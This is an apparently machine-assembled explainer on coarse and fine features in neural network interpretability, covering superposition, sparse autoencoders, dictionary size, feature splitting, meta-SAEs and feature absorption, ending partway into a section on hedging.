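# Coarse and Fine Features in Neural Network Interpretability

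## What is a feature, and how can one be coarser than another?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. Training sets their values automatically, so a finished network comes with no explanation of how it reaches its outputs. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find an explanation by studying the network's internal computations as well as its behavior. Researchers usually begin by breaking the network's internal state into parts, called features, that a person can understand one at a time. A feature of a language model might correspond to French text, the Golden Gate Bridge or a comma.

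The features researchers find depend on how fine-grained their analysis is. One analysis of a language model may find a single feature for punctuation, while another analysis of the same model finds separate features for commas, periods and question marks, and both can be correct. Similarly, physicists can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure or by the motion of every molecule. They have a theory that connects the two descriptions, but interpretability researchers do not yet have one for features.

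### Activations, directions and superposition

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called its activations. A language model does this for every token (a word or a piece of a word) in the text. Each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model still common in interpretability experiments, the residual stream has 768 numbers per token. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a 768-dimensional space, the activation space.

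In some layers, a single coordinate, or neuron, responds to one recognizable thing, such as a curve in an image. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things and are called polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

Researchers therefore look at directions in activation space, each of which is a fixed mixture of coordinates. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a network represents a feature as a direction, and that the activations are roughly a weighted sum of the directions for whatever is present in the input:

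$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $x$ is the vector of activations, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is the strength of that feature on this input, and $b$ is a constant. Only the step that combines the features has to be linear. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that the strengths themselves are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input.

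The strong version of the hypothesis says that every concept has its own direction, and the weak version says that only some do. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) find good support for the weak version, because adding a single direction to a model's activations can change its behavior in the expected way. They also list counterexamples to the strong version, including features that spread over several interacting subspaces, and treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation.

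A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $d$. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks use this to represent more features than they have dimensions. This causes interference, because a measurement along one feature's direction also picks up a little of the other features.

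*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an example with three feature directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is active, with strength $t$, then measuring along its own direction gives $t$ and measuring along either of the others gives $-t/2$, so a decoder that sets negative values to zero recovers all three strengths exactly. If all three features are active at equal strength, their contributions cancel, and no decoder can distinguish the result from an input with no features. Storing features this way is useful only when they are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs.

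Elhage and colleagues observed this tradeoff in small networks. They trained a network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active often, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. At 90% sparsity, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Large language models may do the same, but this is still a hypothesis, since neurons can become polysemantic for other reasons. If they do, researchers can't tell from a layer's width how many features to look for. A layer with 768 dimensions might hold a thousand features or a hundred thousand, so researchers have to choose how many to extract some other way.

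### A property of the data or a part of the model

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues observe in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) that researchers use "feature" both for a component inside a model, such as a neuron or a direction, and for a property of the input, such as a curve or positive sentiment. Philosophers call the internal component the vehicle of a representation and the property its content. Researchers also use the word for different kinds of vehicle. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, linear directions and the nodes of circuits (subnetworks that carry out a particular task), and attributes the ambiguity to real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

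Defining features by their content also has problems. Elhage and colleagues considered three such definitions. If a feature is any function of the input, then an arbitrary mixture like "cat plus car" qualifies. If it is any property that people can understand, the definition excludes properties that a model has discovered and people have not. Elhage and colleagues leaned towards the third definition, that a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, though they admitted that this is slightly circular. It also doesn't settle how fine a feature should be, because a still larger network might devote neurons to finer properties.

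The distinction matters when comparing coarse and fine features. Commas are a kind of punctuation, which is a fact about text, but it takes experiments to find out whether a model has one internal direction for punctuation and another for commas, or only a direction for each separate mark.

### Sparse autoencoders

The most common instrument for such experiments is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on the activations of another network. It has two halves. The encoder turns a vector of activations into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and the decoder rebuilds the activations from that list. In the notation of Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*,

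$$f(x) = \sigma(W^{\text{enc}} x + b^{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W^{\text{dec}} f(x) + b^{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero, and in some designs small positive ones too. Each entry of $f(x)$ is the activation of one latent, the basic learned unit of an SAE. The matching column of $W^{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that the latent contributes to the reconstruction. A latent is part of the SAE and may not match anything the network itself uses. The dictionary size, or width, is the number of latents. L0 is the number of latents with nonzero activation on an input, usually averaged over many inputs.

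Training minimizes a loss with two main terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The squared error favors accurate reconstruction, the penalty $S$ favors sparsity, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. Early SAEs used the sum of the activations (the L1 norm) for $S$ instead of L0, because a count of nonzero entries stays constant under almost every small change in the parameters and so gives training no gradient. An SAE could reduce the L1 penalty without becoming sparser by shrinking every activation and lengthening the decoder columns to compensate, so designers fix the length of the columns. A later design, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest activations. Barez and colleagues give 32 to 150 as the common range for $k$.

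Dictionary size and L0 are separate settings. Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries from 768 to 98,304 latents. As the dictionaries grew, the reconstruction error fell from 2.72 to 1.14, while L0 stayed between 35 and 44. The largest SAE thus uses about as many latents per token as the smaller ones, but draws them from a dictionary up to 128 times as large. One effect of a larger dictionary is feature splitting, in which several specific latents replace a general one.

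An SAE's training loss depends only on how well it reconstructs activations and how few latents it uses. The loss doesn't measure what the latents mean or how the network later uses its activations, so deciding whether the latents are the right parts to divide the network into requires separate evidence.

### Eigenvectors and principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA), an older way to break up activations, uses eigenvectors. Multiplying a vector by a matrix usually changes both its length and its direction. An eigenvector $u$ of a matrix $C$ is a vector that the matrix only scales, so $C u = \lambda u$. The scaling factor $\lambda$ is called the eigenvalue and is unrelated to the sparsity coefficient above. A symmetric matrix with $n$ rows has $n$ mutually perpendicular eigenvectors.

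PCA applies this to the covariance matrix of the data, which records how much each coordinate varies and how much each pair varies together. The matrix's eigenvectors are the principal components, and each eigenvalue is the variance of the data along its component. The top component is the direction in which the data vary most, and each later component is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

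The ranked list of eigenvalues is a spectrum, and a researcher can cut it off after any eigenvalue. Suppose the data have three dimensions and the eigenvalues are 6, 3 and 1. Keeping the top two components preserves 90% of the variance, and no other projection onto two dimensions preserves more. The same method works for other symmetric matrices. Later sections apply it to kernel matrices, which compare data points, and to the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive a network's outputs are to its parameters.

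PCA describes a network's activations using at most as many components as there are dimensions. These components are all perpendicular, and nearly all of them contribute to describing every input. An SAE describes the same activations using many more directions, which need not be perpendicular, and uses only a few for each input. If a network stores features in superposition, meaning it has more features than dimensions, PCA has too few components to give each feature its own.

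*Seven confluence principles*, a statistical study of atomic charges, explains that when two eigenvalues in PCA are equal, any rotation of their eigenvectors within the plane they span is an equally good answer. PCA then determines the plane but not the individual components within it. The study also notes that PCA on a covariance matrix depends on units, so doubling one variable changes the components.

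### Coarse-graining

Coarse-graining a description means replacing it with one that has fewer variables but keeps chosen quantities approximately unchanged. For example, in *Multi-scale structural complexity of natural patterns*, Bagrov, Iakovlev and colleagues (2020) divide an image into small square blocks of pixels, replace each block with a single pixel of the average value, then repeat this on the result. With blocks two pixels wide, ten rounds reduce an image of 4,096 by 4,096 pixels to 4 by 4.

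The average brightness of the whole picture stays exactly the same through every round, and the outline of a mountain lasts through several, but a fine checkerboard of black and white pixels turns uniformly gray in the first. Whether that loss matters depends on the observables, the quantities that the coarse description has to preserve. The round at which the process stops is the cutoff, and the description leaves out any finer detail.

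The rule for merging also affects which differences are lost. *Finding the Edge of Chaos in a Ferromagnet* (2026) describes a rule from the physics of magnets that goes back to Leo Kadanoff. The magnet is a grid of spins, each pointing up or down. A single spin replaces each block of spins and takes the state of the majority. A block of nine with five spins up therefore gives the same result as a block with all nine up, whereas averaging would distinguish them.

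In both examples, the grid determines what to merge, because neighboring pixels and neighboring spins belong together, but features have no such grid. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) describe this as a central difficulty in applying the physics to neural networks. Physics has distance or energy as a scale, whereas each interpretability tool has its own, such as the dictionary size of an SAE or the share of variance that PCA retains. They argue that a good cutoff in the tool should respect the finest detail the network has learned, but they consider the network's natural scales still undiscovered.

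### Three kinds of hierarchy

One feature can be coarser than another in at least three senses.

A hierarchy of features can be based on meaning alone, without reference to any trained model. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a parent feature, "punctuation mark", whose children are "comma", "period" and "question mark". A child is present only when its parent is, since every comma is a punctuation mark, but the parent can be present without that child because a punctuation mark need not be a comma.

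A hierarchy can instead come from the resolution of the tool. A small dictionary might have one latent for scientists, while a larger one might have separate latents for Einstein and Turing. The small dictionary then gives a coarser description than the large one, regardless of what their latents mean.

Finally, features can be ordered by eigenvalue. Directions with large eigenvalues count as coarse and those with small eigenvalues as fine, so lowering the cutoff adds detail.

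These three views do not always describe the same structure. Meaning and dictionary size agree in the scientist example, but Leask and colleagues describe a case where they do not. In their example, each input shows one of three shapes in one of three colors. A small SAE can learn six latents, one for each shape and each color, and use two per input. A larger SAE can learn nine latents, one for each combination, and use only one per input, which the sparsity penalty favors. The larger dictionary has merged features as well as divided them. The result is not a tree, because "blue square" is a child of both "blue" and "square".

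Even in a simple case, the directions that PCA ranks by eigenvalue may not correspond to meaningful features. Suppose that 20% of tokens are punctuation marks, half of those are commas, and a model adds one unit along a punctuation direction for every mark and one unit along a perpendicular comma direction for every comma. PCA recovers neither direction because commas and punctuation occur together. The top component is a blend, with about 0.65 units of comma for each unit of punctuation, and the other component is a contrast between the two. PCA ranks these components correctly by variance, but each one mixes the parent feature, punctuation, with its child, commas.

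Greenspan and colleagues argue that the hierarchy of features a language model learns from text need not match the scales in the spectrum of a kernel matrix. They consider relating or combining the different scales a core problem for the field. The following sections cover when the three orderings agree, beginning with what happens to an SAE's latents as its dictionary grows.

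## What changes when a sparse autoencoder gets a larger dictionary?

When researchers give an SAE a larger dictionary, some of the new latents are narrower versions of latents in a smaller SAE, and others respond to things the smaller SAE missed. Researchers at Anthropic reported both effects in 2023 and 2024. In later experiments, researchers measured these effects and also found that some latents in large SAEs are combinations of simpler ones.

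### The first reports

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs of several sizes on a one-layer language model. The smallest, with 512 latents, had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. In an SAE with 4,096 latents, three covered the same text, and an SAE with 16,384 had many more. They called this effect feature splitting.

One of the three latents fired mainly on letters in base64 and another mainly on digits. This distinction helps the model predict the next token because the tokenizer merges neighboring digits into one token, so the token after a digit is usually not another digit. The third latent followed no obvious rule, but when the researchers decoded the strings that activated it most, they found ordinary text.

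Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an SAE with an unlimited dictionary would find an idealized set of "true features". Many of these would form tight clusters, and a small SAE would cover each cluster with one or a few less specific latents. If so, the exact dictionary size would not matter much, because a small dictionary would still give a fair summary of the full set of features.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, using dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. A San Francisco latent in the smallest SAE split into two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The two larger SAEs also had a group of latents about earthquakes, while the nearest latents in the smallest SAE were unrelated to earthquakes.

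Whether a concept had a latent depended largely on how often it appeared in text. Chemical elements mentioned frequently in the training data almost always had one, while rare elements did not, and larger SAEs had latents for rarer concepts. As a rough rule, a dictionary had an even chance of including a concept when the concept's frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working latents. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would therefore need a dictionary with about a billion working latents. The largest SAE had about 12 million, since about 65% of its latents never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens.

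Even in their largest SAE, Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Claude 3 Sonnet could list them all. They warned that an SAE can still represent something that has no latent of its own. For example, it could represent New York City by combining a latent for large cities that are not capitals with a latent for places in New York State.

### Canonical units

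Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. A unique set has no equally good alternatives, a complete set leaves out nothing needed to explain the network, and an atomic set contains only features that cannot be broken down into smaller ones. The "true features" conjectured by Bricken and colleagues would be canonical in this sense. If larger dictionaries brought SAEs closer to these features, researchers could train the largest SAE possible with their resources and treat its latents as the parts of the network.

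Leask and colleagues tested this idea with two methods. They used SAE stitching to find out whether small SAEs are complete, and meta-SAEs to find out whether the latents of large SAEs are atomic.

### SAE stitching

Stitching moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one for the same layer and measures how the reconstruction changes. An SAE's reconstruction is a sum with one term per latent, so latents from two SAEs can go into a single sum:

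$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i \in S} f_i(x)\, d_i + \sum_{j \in L} f_j(x)\, d_j$$

Here $S$ is the set of latents kept from the smaller SAE, and $L$ is the set taken from the larger one. Each latent keeps its own encoder, so it fires on the same inputs as before. The constant $b$ is a weighted average of the two SAEs' constants, which are almost identical.

To find a match for each latent in the larger SAE, Leask and colleagues first compared its decoder direction with every decoder direction in the smaller SAE. They kept the highest cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. If this was below a threshold, they called the latent novel. Otherwise, they called it a reconstruction latent, because it rebuilds something that the smaller SAE already represents.

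They chose the threshold by adding latents to the smaller SAE one at a time and measuring the error. A latent that supplies missing information should lower the error, but a duplicate should raise it. For example, if the activations contain one unit of some direction and two latents each contribute one unit, the reconstruction overshoots by one unit. In GPT-2 Small, added latents tended to lower the error when their similarity was below about 0.7 and raise it above that. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, the change came at about 0.4.

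In a July 2024 post about the first of these experiments, Bussmann and Leask gave the counts for one pair of GPT-2 SAEs, with 768 and 1,536 latents. They classed 657 of the larger SAE's latents as novel, and 628 of these lowered the error when added individually. The other 879 were reconstruction latents, of which 598 raised the error and 281 lowered it. The threshold is therefore a good guide to which latents add information, but a weaker guide to which ones are redundant. Bussmann and Leask called their choice of threshold somewhat arbitrary.

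One novel latent fires on the phrase "make sure". The closest latent in the smaller SAE fires on words such as "suggest" and "note", and its similarity to the novel latent is only 0.35. When the phrase is present, reconstruction error rises by 0.59 in the smaller SAE but only 0.29 in the larger one. Adding all 657 novel latents to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%. The complete 1,536-latent SAE has 18% less error than the smaller one, so the novel latents account for about half of the improvement.

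Some latents might lack a match because of chance differences between training runs, not because of dictionary size. Leask and colleagues checked this by comparing SAEs of the same size, and 94% of the latents had a match above 0.7. Only 57% did in the pair of different sizes above, so chance explains at most a small part of the missing matches.

Reconstruction latents have to be swapped in rather than added, because adding them counts the same information twice. Leask and colleagues drew a graph that links a latent in the smaller SAE to a latent in the larger one whenever their similarity exceeds the threshold. The links sort the matched latents into separate groups. A group may contain one latent from each SAE, such as a pair for the word "with" whose similarity is 0.99, or one latent from the smaller SAE and several from the larger, which is feature splitting. For each swap, they removed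 a group's latents from the smaller SAE and inserted the group's latents from the larger one.

They used both operations to gradually turn the 768-latent SAE into one with 12,288 latents, doubling the size four times. At each doubling, they first added the novel latents, which lowered the error but raised L0 because they removed none. Then they made the swaps, which lowered L0 because the larger SAE represents the same information with fewer active latents. The error also fell on average during the swaps, although most swaps raise it when tested individually.

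The full series of eight GPT-2 SAEs shows the combined result. Leask and colleagues used the same sparsity coefficient for all of them.

| Dictionary size | Reconstruction error | L0 |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 2.72 | 35.2 |
| 1,536 | 2.22 | 39.5 |
| 3,072 | 1.89 | 42.4 |
| 6,144 | 1.63 | 43.8 |
| 12,288 | 1.46 | 43.9 |
| 24,576 | 1.33 | 42.9 |
| 49,152 | 1.21 | 42.4 |
| 98,304 | 1.14 | 43.9 |

Each doubling of the dictionary reduces the error by less than the previous one. L0 rises at first and then levels off, even though every doubling adds latents that the smaller SAE lacked. In Gemma 2 2B, going from 16,384 to 32,768 latents reduced the error from 1.72 to 1.59 and L0 from 43.4 to 41.5, and stitching again produced a smooth path between the two SAEs.

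Bussmann and Leask also built "Frankenstein" SAEs without the swaps, by collecting novel latents from SAEs of increasing size into one dictionary and retraining the decoder. A Frankenstein SAE with 40,214 latents had a lower error than the ordinary SAE with 98,304. But Frankenstein SAEs use many more latents per token (L0). One with 10,485 latents had an L0 of about 110, against 44 for an ordinary SAE of similar size. Weakening the sparsity penalty of an ordinary SAE also lowers the error and raises L0, so the comparison does not show that the Frankenstein dictionary is better.

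The whole procedure relies on decoder similarity to test whether two latents match. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that this similarity and the similarity of the latents' activations can vary independently, even when both SAEs reconstruct the data perfectly. Suppose a latent splits into four that share its direction but never fire together, each with a quarter of its activity, measured by squared activation. Each of the four has a decoder similarity of 1 to the original but an activation similarity of only 0.5. Decoder similarity alone therefore cannot distinguish a copy of a latent from one that covers only part of its activity.

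The two measures often agree. For the GPT-2 autoencoders with 768 and 1,536 latents, Leask and colleagues found that one measure explained 87% of the variance in the other among pairs of latents with a similarity above 0.5. The Gemma threshold of 0.4 is below that range, so the Gemma classification has less support.

### Why larger dictionaries combine features

Bricken and colleagues observed that latents both split and merge as the dictionary grows. Leask and colleagues later found the same pattern using stitching. They found that some reconstruction latents in the larger SAE were similar to several latents in the smaller one, whereas splitting alone would give each latent at most one parent. They interpret these latents as compositions, meaning that each represents a combination of features.

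The earlier example of colored shapes shows how training produces them. Suppose the network has a direction for each of the three colors and three shapes, all perpendicular and of length one, and represents a blue square by adding the "blue" and "square" directions. The six-latent SAE, which has one latent for each color and each shape, reconstructs a blue square exactly with two latents active at strength 1, so its activations sum to 2.

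The sum of two perpendicular vectors of length one has length $\sqrt{2}$, so in the nine-latent SAE the "blue square" latent alone reconstructs the input exactly with an activation of about 1.41. L0 falls from 2 to 1 and the sum of activations falls by 29%. Since both SAEs have zero error, the nine-latent one has the lower loss under either measure of sparsity.

The loss does not penalize dictionary size, so only a lack of latents keeps an SAE from learning combinations of features. Representing ten colors and ten shapes separately takes 20 latents, while representing every combination takes 100. A small SAE has to keep colors and shapes separate, but a large one can reduce its loss by giving each combination its own latent, even if the network itself handles color and shape independently.

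In this example, "blue square" has a similarity of $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, with each of "blue" and "square". This is just above the threshold for GPT-2, so stitching would link the combination to both parts. The links would join all fifteen latents into one group, and swapping that group would halve L0 without changing the error.

The same arithmetic applies to splitting. Suppose a network represents each comma, period or question mark by adding a direction for punctuation to a direction for the particular mark, with all four directions again perpendicular and of length one. An SAE could learn all four directions and use two latents per mark, or it could learn one latent for each of the three sums and use one per mark. Both reconstruct every mark exactly, but the three-latent version is sparser and has no latent for punctuation in general, although the network has a direction for it.

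For this reason, a split latent is poor evidence about how the network organizes the concept. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2025 paper on SAE training, points out that the lost category may be the one that matters for the model's behavior. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), a mathematical study of which dictionaries minimize such losses, argues that dictionary learning "cannot help splitting hierarchies". An SAE that splits a general feature therefore does not show that the network lacks one. (In a related failure, absorption, the general latent survives but stops firing on some of its cases.)

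### Meta-SAEs

When a large SAE merges colors and shapes into single latents, each latent's decoder direction still contains the directions for its color and shape. "Blue square" and "blue circle" both contain the direction for "blue", which gives them a similarity of 0.5. With enough such latents, a second SAE can be trained to find the directions they share. Leask and colleagues call this second SAE a meta-SAE and its latents meta-latents. It is trained on the first SAE's decoder directions instead of a network's activations.

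"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" trained a meta-SAE, a second sparse autoencoder (SAE), on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, which were too few to give each direction its own. It used an average of four to reconstruct each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system broke down into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

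To check that such lists are informative, the researchers had the language model GPT-4o-mini write a description of each latent and meta-latent. They then showed it the descriptions of the meta-latents in one decomposition and asked which of five latents the list belonged to. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 random latents, where guessing would give 20%.

The meta-latents also resemble the latents of a small SAE. Leask and colleagues compared them with those of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents, a similar number, trained directly on GPT-2's activations. Many of the meta-latents had a close match. When they replaced every meta-latent's direction with the most similar direction from an ordinary SAE and retrained only the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse. Combining a few general latents from a small SAE can therefore approximate much of what a large SAE represents with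 one specific latent.

The meta-SAE's approximation is rough, explaining about 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The parts may also reflect the geometry of those directions more than the network's computation. Bricken and colleagues suggested that related features have similar directions because they have similar effects on the model's predictions. An Einstein direction could therefore overlap with a scientist direction even if the network never assembles "Einstein" from parts. The decomposition shows that the latent's direction is not atomic. To show that the network treats the latent as a compound, researchers would have to change the parts separately and observe the effects.

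It is also unclear whether a useful latent has to be atomic. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, accepts that a latent for Einstein may be worth including in the dictionary, but argues that blended latents cause problems when used to steer a model, because changing one concept also changes others. Levinson trained an SAE and a meta-SAE together on GPT-2 Large and penalized the SAE whenever the meta-SAE could easily reconstruct the SAE's decoder directions.

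The penalty reduced the average correlation between the firing patterns of pairs of latents by 7.5%. Scores on an automated test of how well a description fits a latent rose by 7.6%, but reconstruction error also rose by 9.3%. One latent for the word "too" split into a latent for "excessively" and another for "also". A stronger penalty made the correlations worse and raised the error by 13% to 20%. Levinson suggests that the stronger penalty pushed directions apart even where their similarity reflected real structure in the data.

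### Is there a right dictionary size?

The stitching results for the GPT-2 and Gemma SAEs show that a smaller dictionary misses information that a larger one captures. The meta-SAE results, which come from GPT-2 alone, show that many latents in a large dictionary are not atomic. Enlarging the dictionary captures more information but encourages non-atomic latents, because an SAE with spare latents can lower its loss by learning combinations of features. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size is likely to yield canonical units.

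Canonical units may still exist despite this result. The colored-shapes example assumes a network with six simple features, which the large SAE misses because of its sparsity penalty. A different training method might find them. Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist. They studied two fairly small language models, and their SAEs were smaller than those for Claude 3 Sonnet.

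*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) defends a version of the original conjecture. It gives evidence that many latents persist across dictionary sizes, and that some general latents that disappear as the dictionary grows return in still larger SAEs.

For practical work, Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. In one test, they used a single latent to predict a known property of a text, such as its language or the sentiment of a product review. The best dictionary size varied across datasets. In another test, they removed the latents most relevant to one concept and checked whether a classifier for that concept lost accuracy while classifiers for other concepts kept theirs. Scores generally fell as the dictionary grew, though not at every step.

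## Why does learning a specific feature damage the general one?

A general latent can remain in a large dictionary but stop firing on some inputs that contain its feature. This is called feature absorption, and it happens when a latent for a more specific feature takes over the general latent's part of the reconstruction, so the SAE can use one active latent instead of two. Absorption is harder to notice than feature splitting because the general latent still looks correct on the inputs where it fires.

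### A two-feature example

Suppose a network represents the property "starts with S" by a direction $a$ and the word "short" by a direction $b$, where $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular unit vectors. Since "short" starts with S, $a$ is the parent and $b$ is the child. If we ignore all other features, the word "snake" produces the activation vector $a$, and "short" produces $a + b$.

An SAE with two latents could learn the directions $a$ and $b$ and use both to rebuild "short". It could instead learn $a$ and $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$, and rebuild "short" exactly with the second latent alone. This lowers L0 from 2 to 1 and the sum of activations from 2 to about 1.41. The SAE in the earlier example of colored shapes needed extra latents to get the same reduction, but this one doesn't.

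The parent latent now has to stay silent on "short", or the reconstruction would include $a$ twice. An encoder row of $a - b$ achieves this:

$$(a-b)\cdot a = 1, \qquad (a-b)\cdot(a+b) = 0$$

The parent latent therefore fires on "snake" but not on "short". Its decoder direction is still exactly $a$, so a researcher looking at that direction or at the words that activate the latent would label it "starts with S" and miss the exception.

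If the word "short" makes up a tenth of the inputs that start with S, absorption lowers the mean L0 on those inputs from 1.1 to 1.0 and the mean sum of activations from 1.1 to 1.04. The dictionaries with and without absorption both have zero reconstruction error, so the one with absorption has the lower loss.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024), the first systematic study of the effect, described a continuous path from one solution to the other. At a point $\delta$ between 0 and 1, the parent's encoder row is $a - \delta b$ and the child's decoder column is $b + \delta a$. On "short", the parent latent fires at $1 - \delta$ and the child latent at 1. The reconstruction stays exact along the path while the sum of activations falls from 2 to 1, so gradient descent can move towards absorption without first increasing the loss. This calculation lets the child's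 decoder column grow longer, but if all columns are fixed at length one, the sum is $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which also falls steadily, from 2 to 1.41.

Shi and colleagues point out that this proof compares only the dictionaries on one path, so it doesn't show that the best possible dictionary absorbs. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) reports a separate proof, from a research agenda called MAIS, that the best dictionary for a nested pair of features has one direction for the parent and one for the sum of parent and child.

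Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues also observed absorption in training. They generated data from four perpendicular features and trained an SAE with four latents. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature (the child) could fire only together with another (the parent), the SAE absorbed the parent into the child's latent but still recovered the two unrelated features.

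Absorption can also be partial. When the parent feature's strength varied, its latent still fired on child inputs, but at about 0.22 instead of 1. The child's latent adds the parent and child features in a fixed ratio, so the parent's latent has to correct the difference when the actual ratio is not the same. Partial absorption also appeared when the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time, so the effect does not require a perfect hierarchy.

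### The first-letter experiments

A missing activation is hard to identify because nobody has a list of a language model's true features. Chanin and colleagues therefore chose a property with a known answer, the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that listed words with their first letters, leaving the model to supply the first letter of the last word. They then examined the residual stream at that word.

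For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the property from the full activations, and compared it with the SAE latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's. The SAEs came from Google DeepMind's public Gemma Scope collection and had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

No SAE latent matched the probes. In SAEs with a low L0, the letter latents were usually right when they fired but missed many words. In SAEs with a high L0, they missed fewer words but also fired on wrong ones.

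One latent in layer 3 seemed to represent "starts with S". Its F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and misses, was 0.81 out of 1. It fired on most S-words but not on "short", where a latent for variants of that word fired instead. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

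Shi and colleagues tested whether the model used this contribution by setting latents to zero one at a time, which is called ablation. They measured the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other letters. Ablating the "short" latent lowered this difference by more than 6, while ablating any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. After they removed the probe direction from the "short" latent, ablating it no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore getting the letter S from the part of the "short" latent that pointed along the probe direction.

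### Measuring the absorption rate

A letter latent can also miss words because of ordinary splitting. One SAE had separate latents for lowercase "l" and uppercase "L", and each missed only the L-words that the other covered.

Chanin and colleagues separated the two effects with k-sparse probes, classifiers that can use only $k$ latents. They selected the most useful latents for each letter and increased $k$ one step at a time. If another latent raised F1 by more than 0.03, they counted it as part of a split.

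They then looked for words that the full linear probe classified correctly but on which all of the split latents were silent. For each such word, they estimated the effect of ablating every active latent. They counted an absorption if the latent with the largest effect had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and if its effect exceeded the next largest by at least 1. The absorption rate for a letter is

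$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{number of absorptions}}{\text{number of words the probe classifies correctly as positive}}$$

Every SAE tested showed some absorption, including SAEs trained for the study on two other small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. In Gemma Scope, mean absorption rates reached about 0.35. The rate rose as dictionary size grew and as L0 fell, but it had no clear pattern across layers. The increase with dictionary size fits the two-feature example, because a larger dictionary has more latents for particular words, and each can absorb part of a letter feature.

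These rates probably miss some cases, because the method doesn't count partial absorption or cases in which several latents share the parent's contribution. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, where the model has already copied the letter to a later position in the text. The rates may also include false positives. Chanin and colleagues set the thresholds by inspecting examples and, as Shi and colleagues note, gave no estimate of false positives. Comparing rates across SAEs is therefore more informative than any single rate.

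*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, extended the measurement to all layers, partial absorption and groups of absorbing latents. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes the scoring rule, which measures how much of the activation along the probe direction comes from the main letter latents and how much from up to three others. Full absorption requires the main latents to be inactive and one other latent to supply at least 40%. The rule uses directions instead of ablation, so it works in late layers but gives less evidence that the model uses the absorbed information.

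The reliability of the newer score is uncertain. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six SAEBench tests for noise and validity but left out the absorption test because it diagnoses one failure and does not measure general quality.

Absorption matters most when a latent has to detect every case. A latent for deceptive behavior could look accurate on every example a researcher inspects and still miss the kinds of deception that have their own latents.

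### Hedging in small dictionaries

Absorption gets worse as dictionaries grow, but a small dictionary causes a different error, which *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) named hedging. An SAE with too few latents mixes correlated features into the latents it has.

Suppose the SAE has only one latent for the same two features. The latent uses the same direction to encode and decode, and the child again occurs in a tenth of parent inputs. If that direction is $a$, the SAE reconstructs parent-only inputs exactly, with a squared error of 0, but misses $b$ completely on child inputs, with a squared error of 1. The mean squared error over parent inputs is therefore 0.1.

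The direction with the lowest error is the top eigenvector of the matrix of average products of the coordinates:

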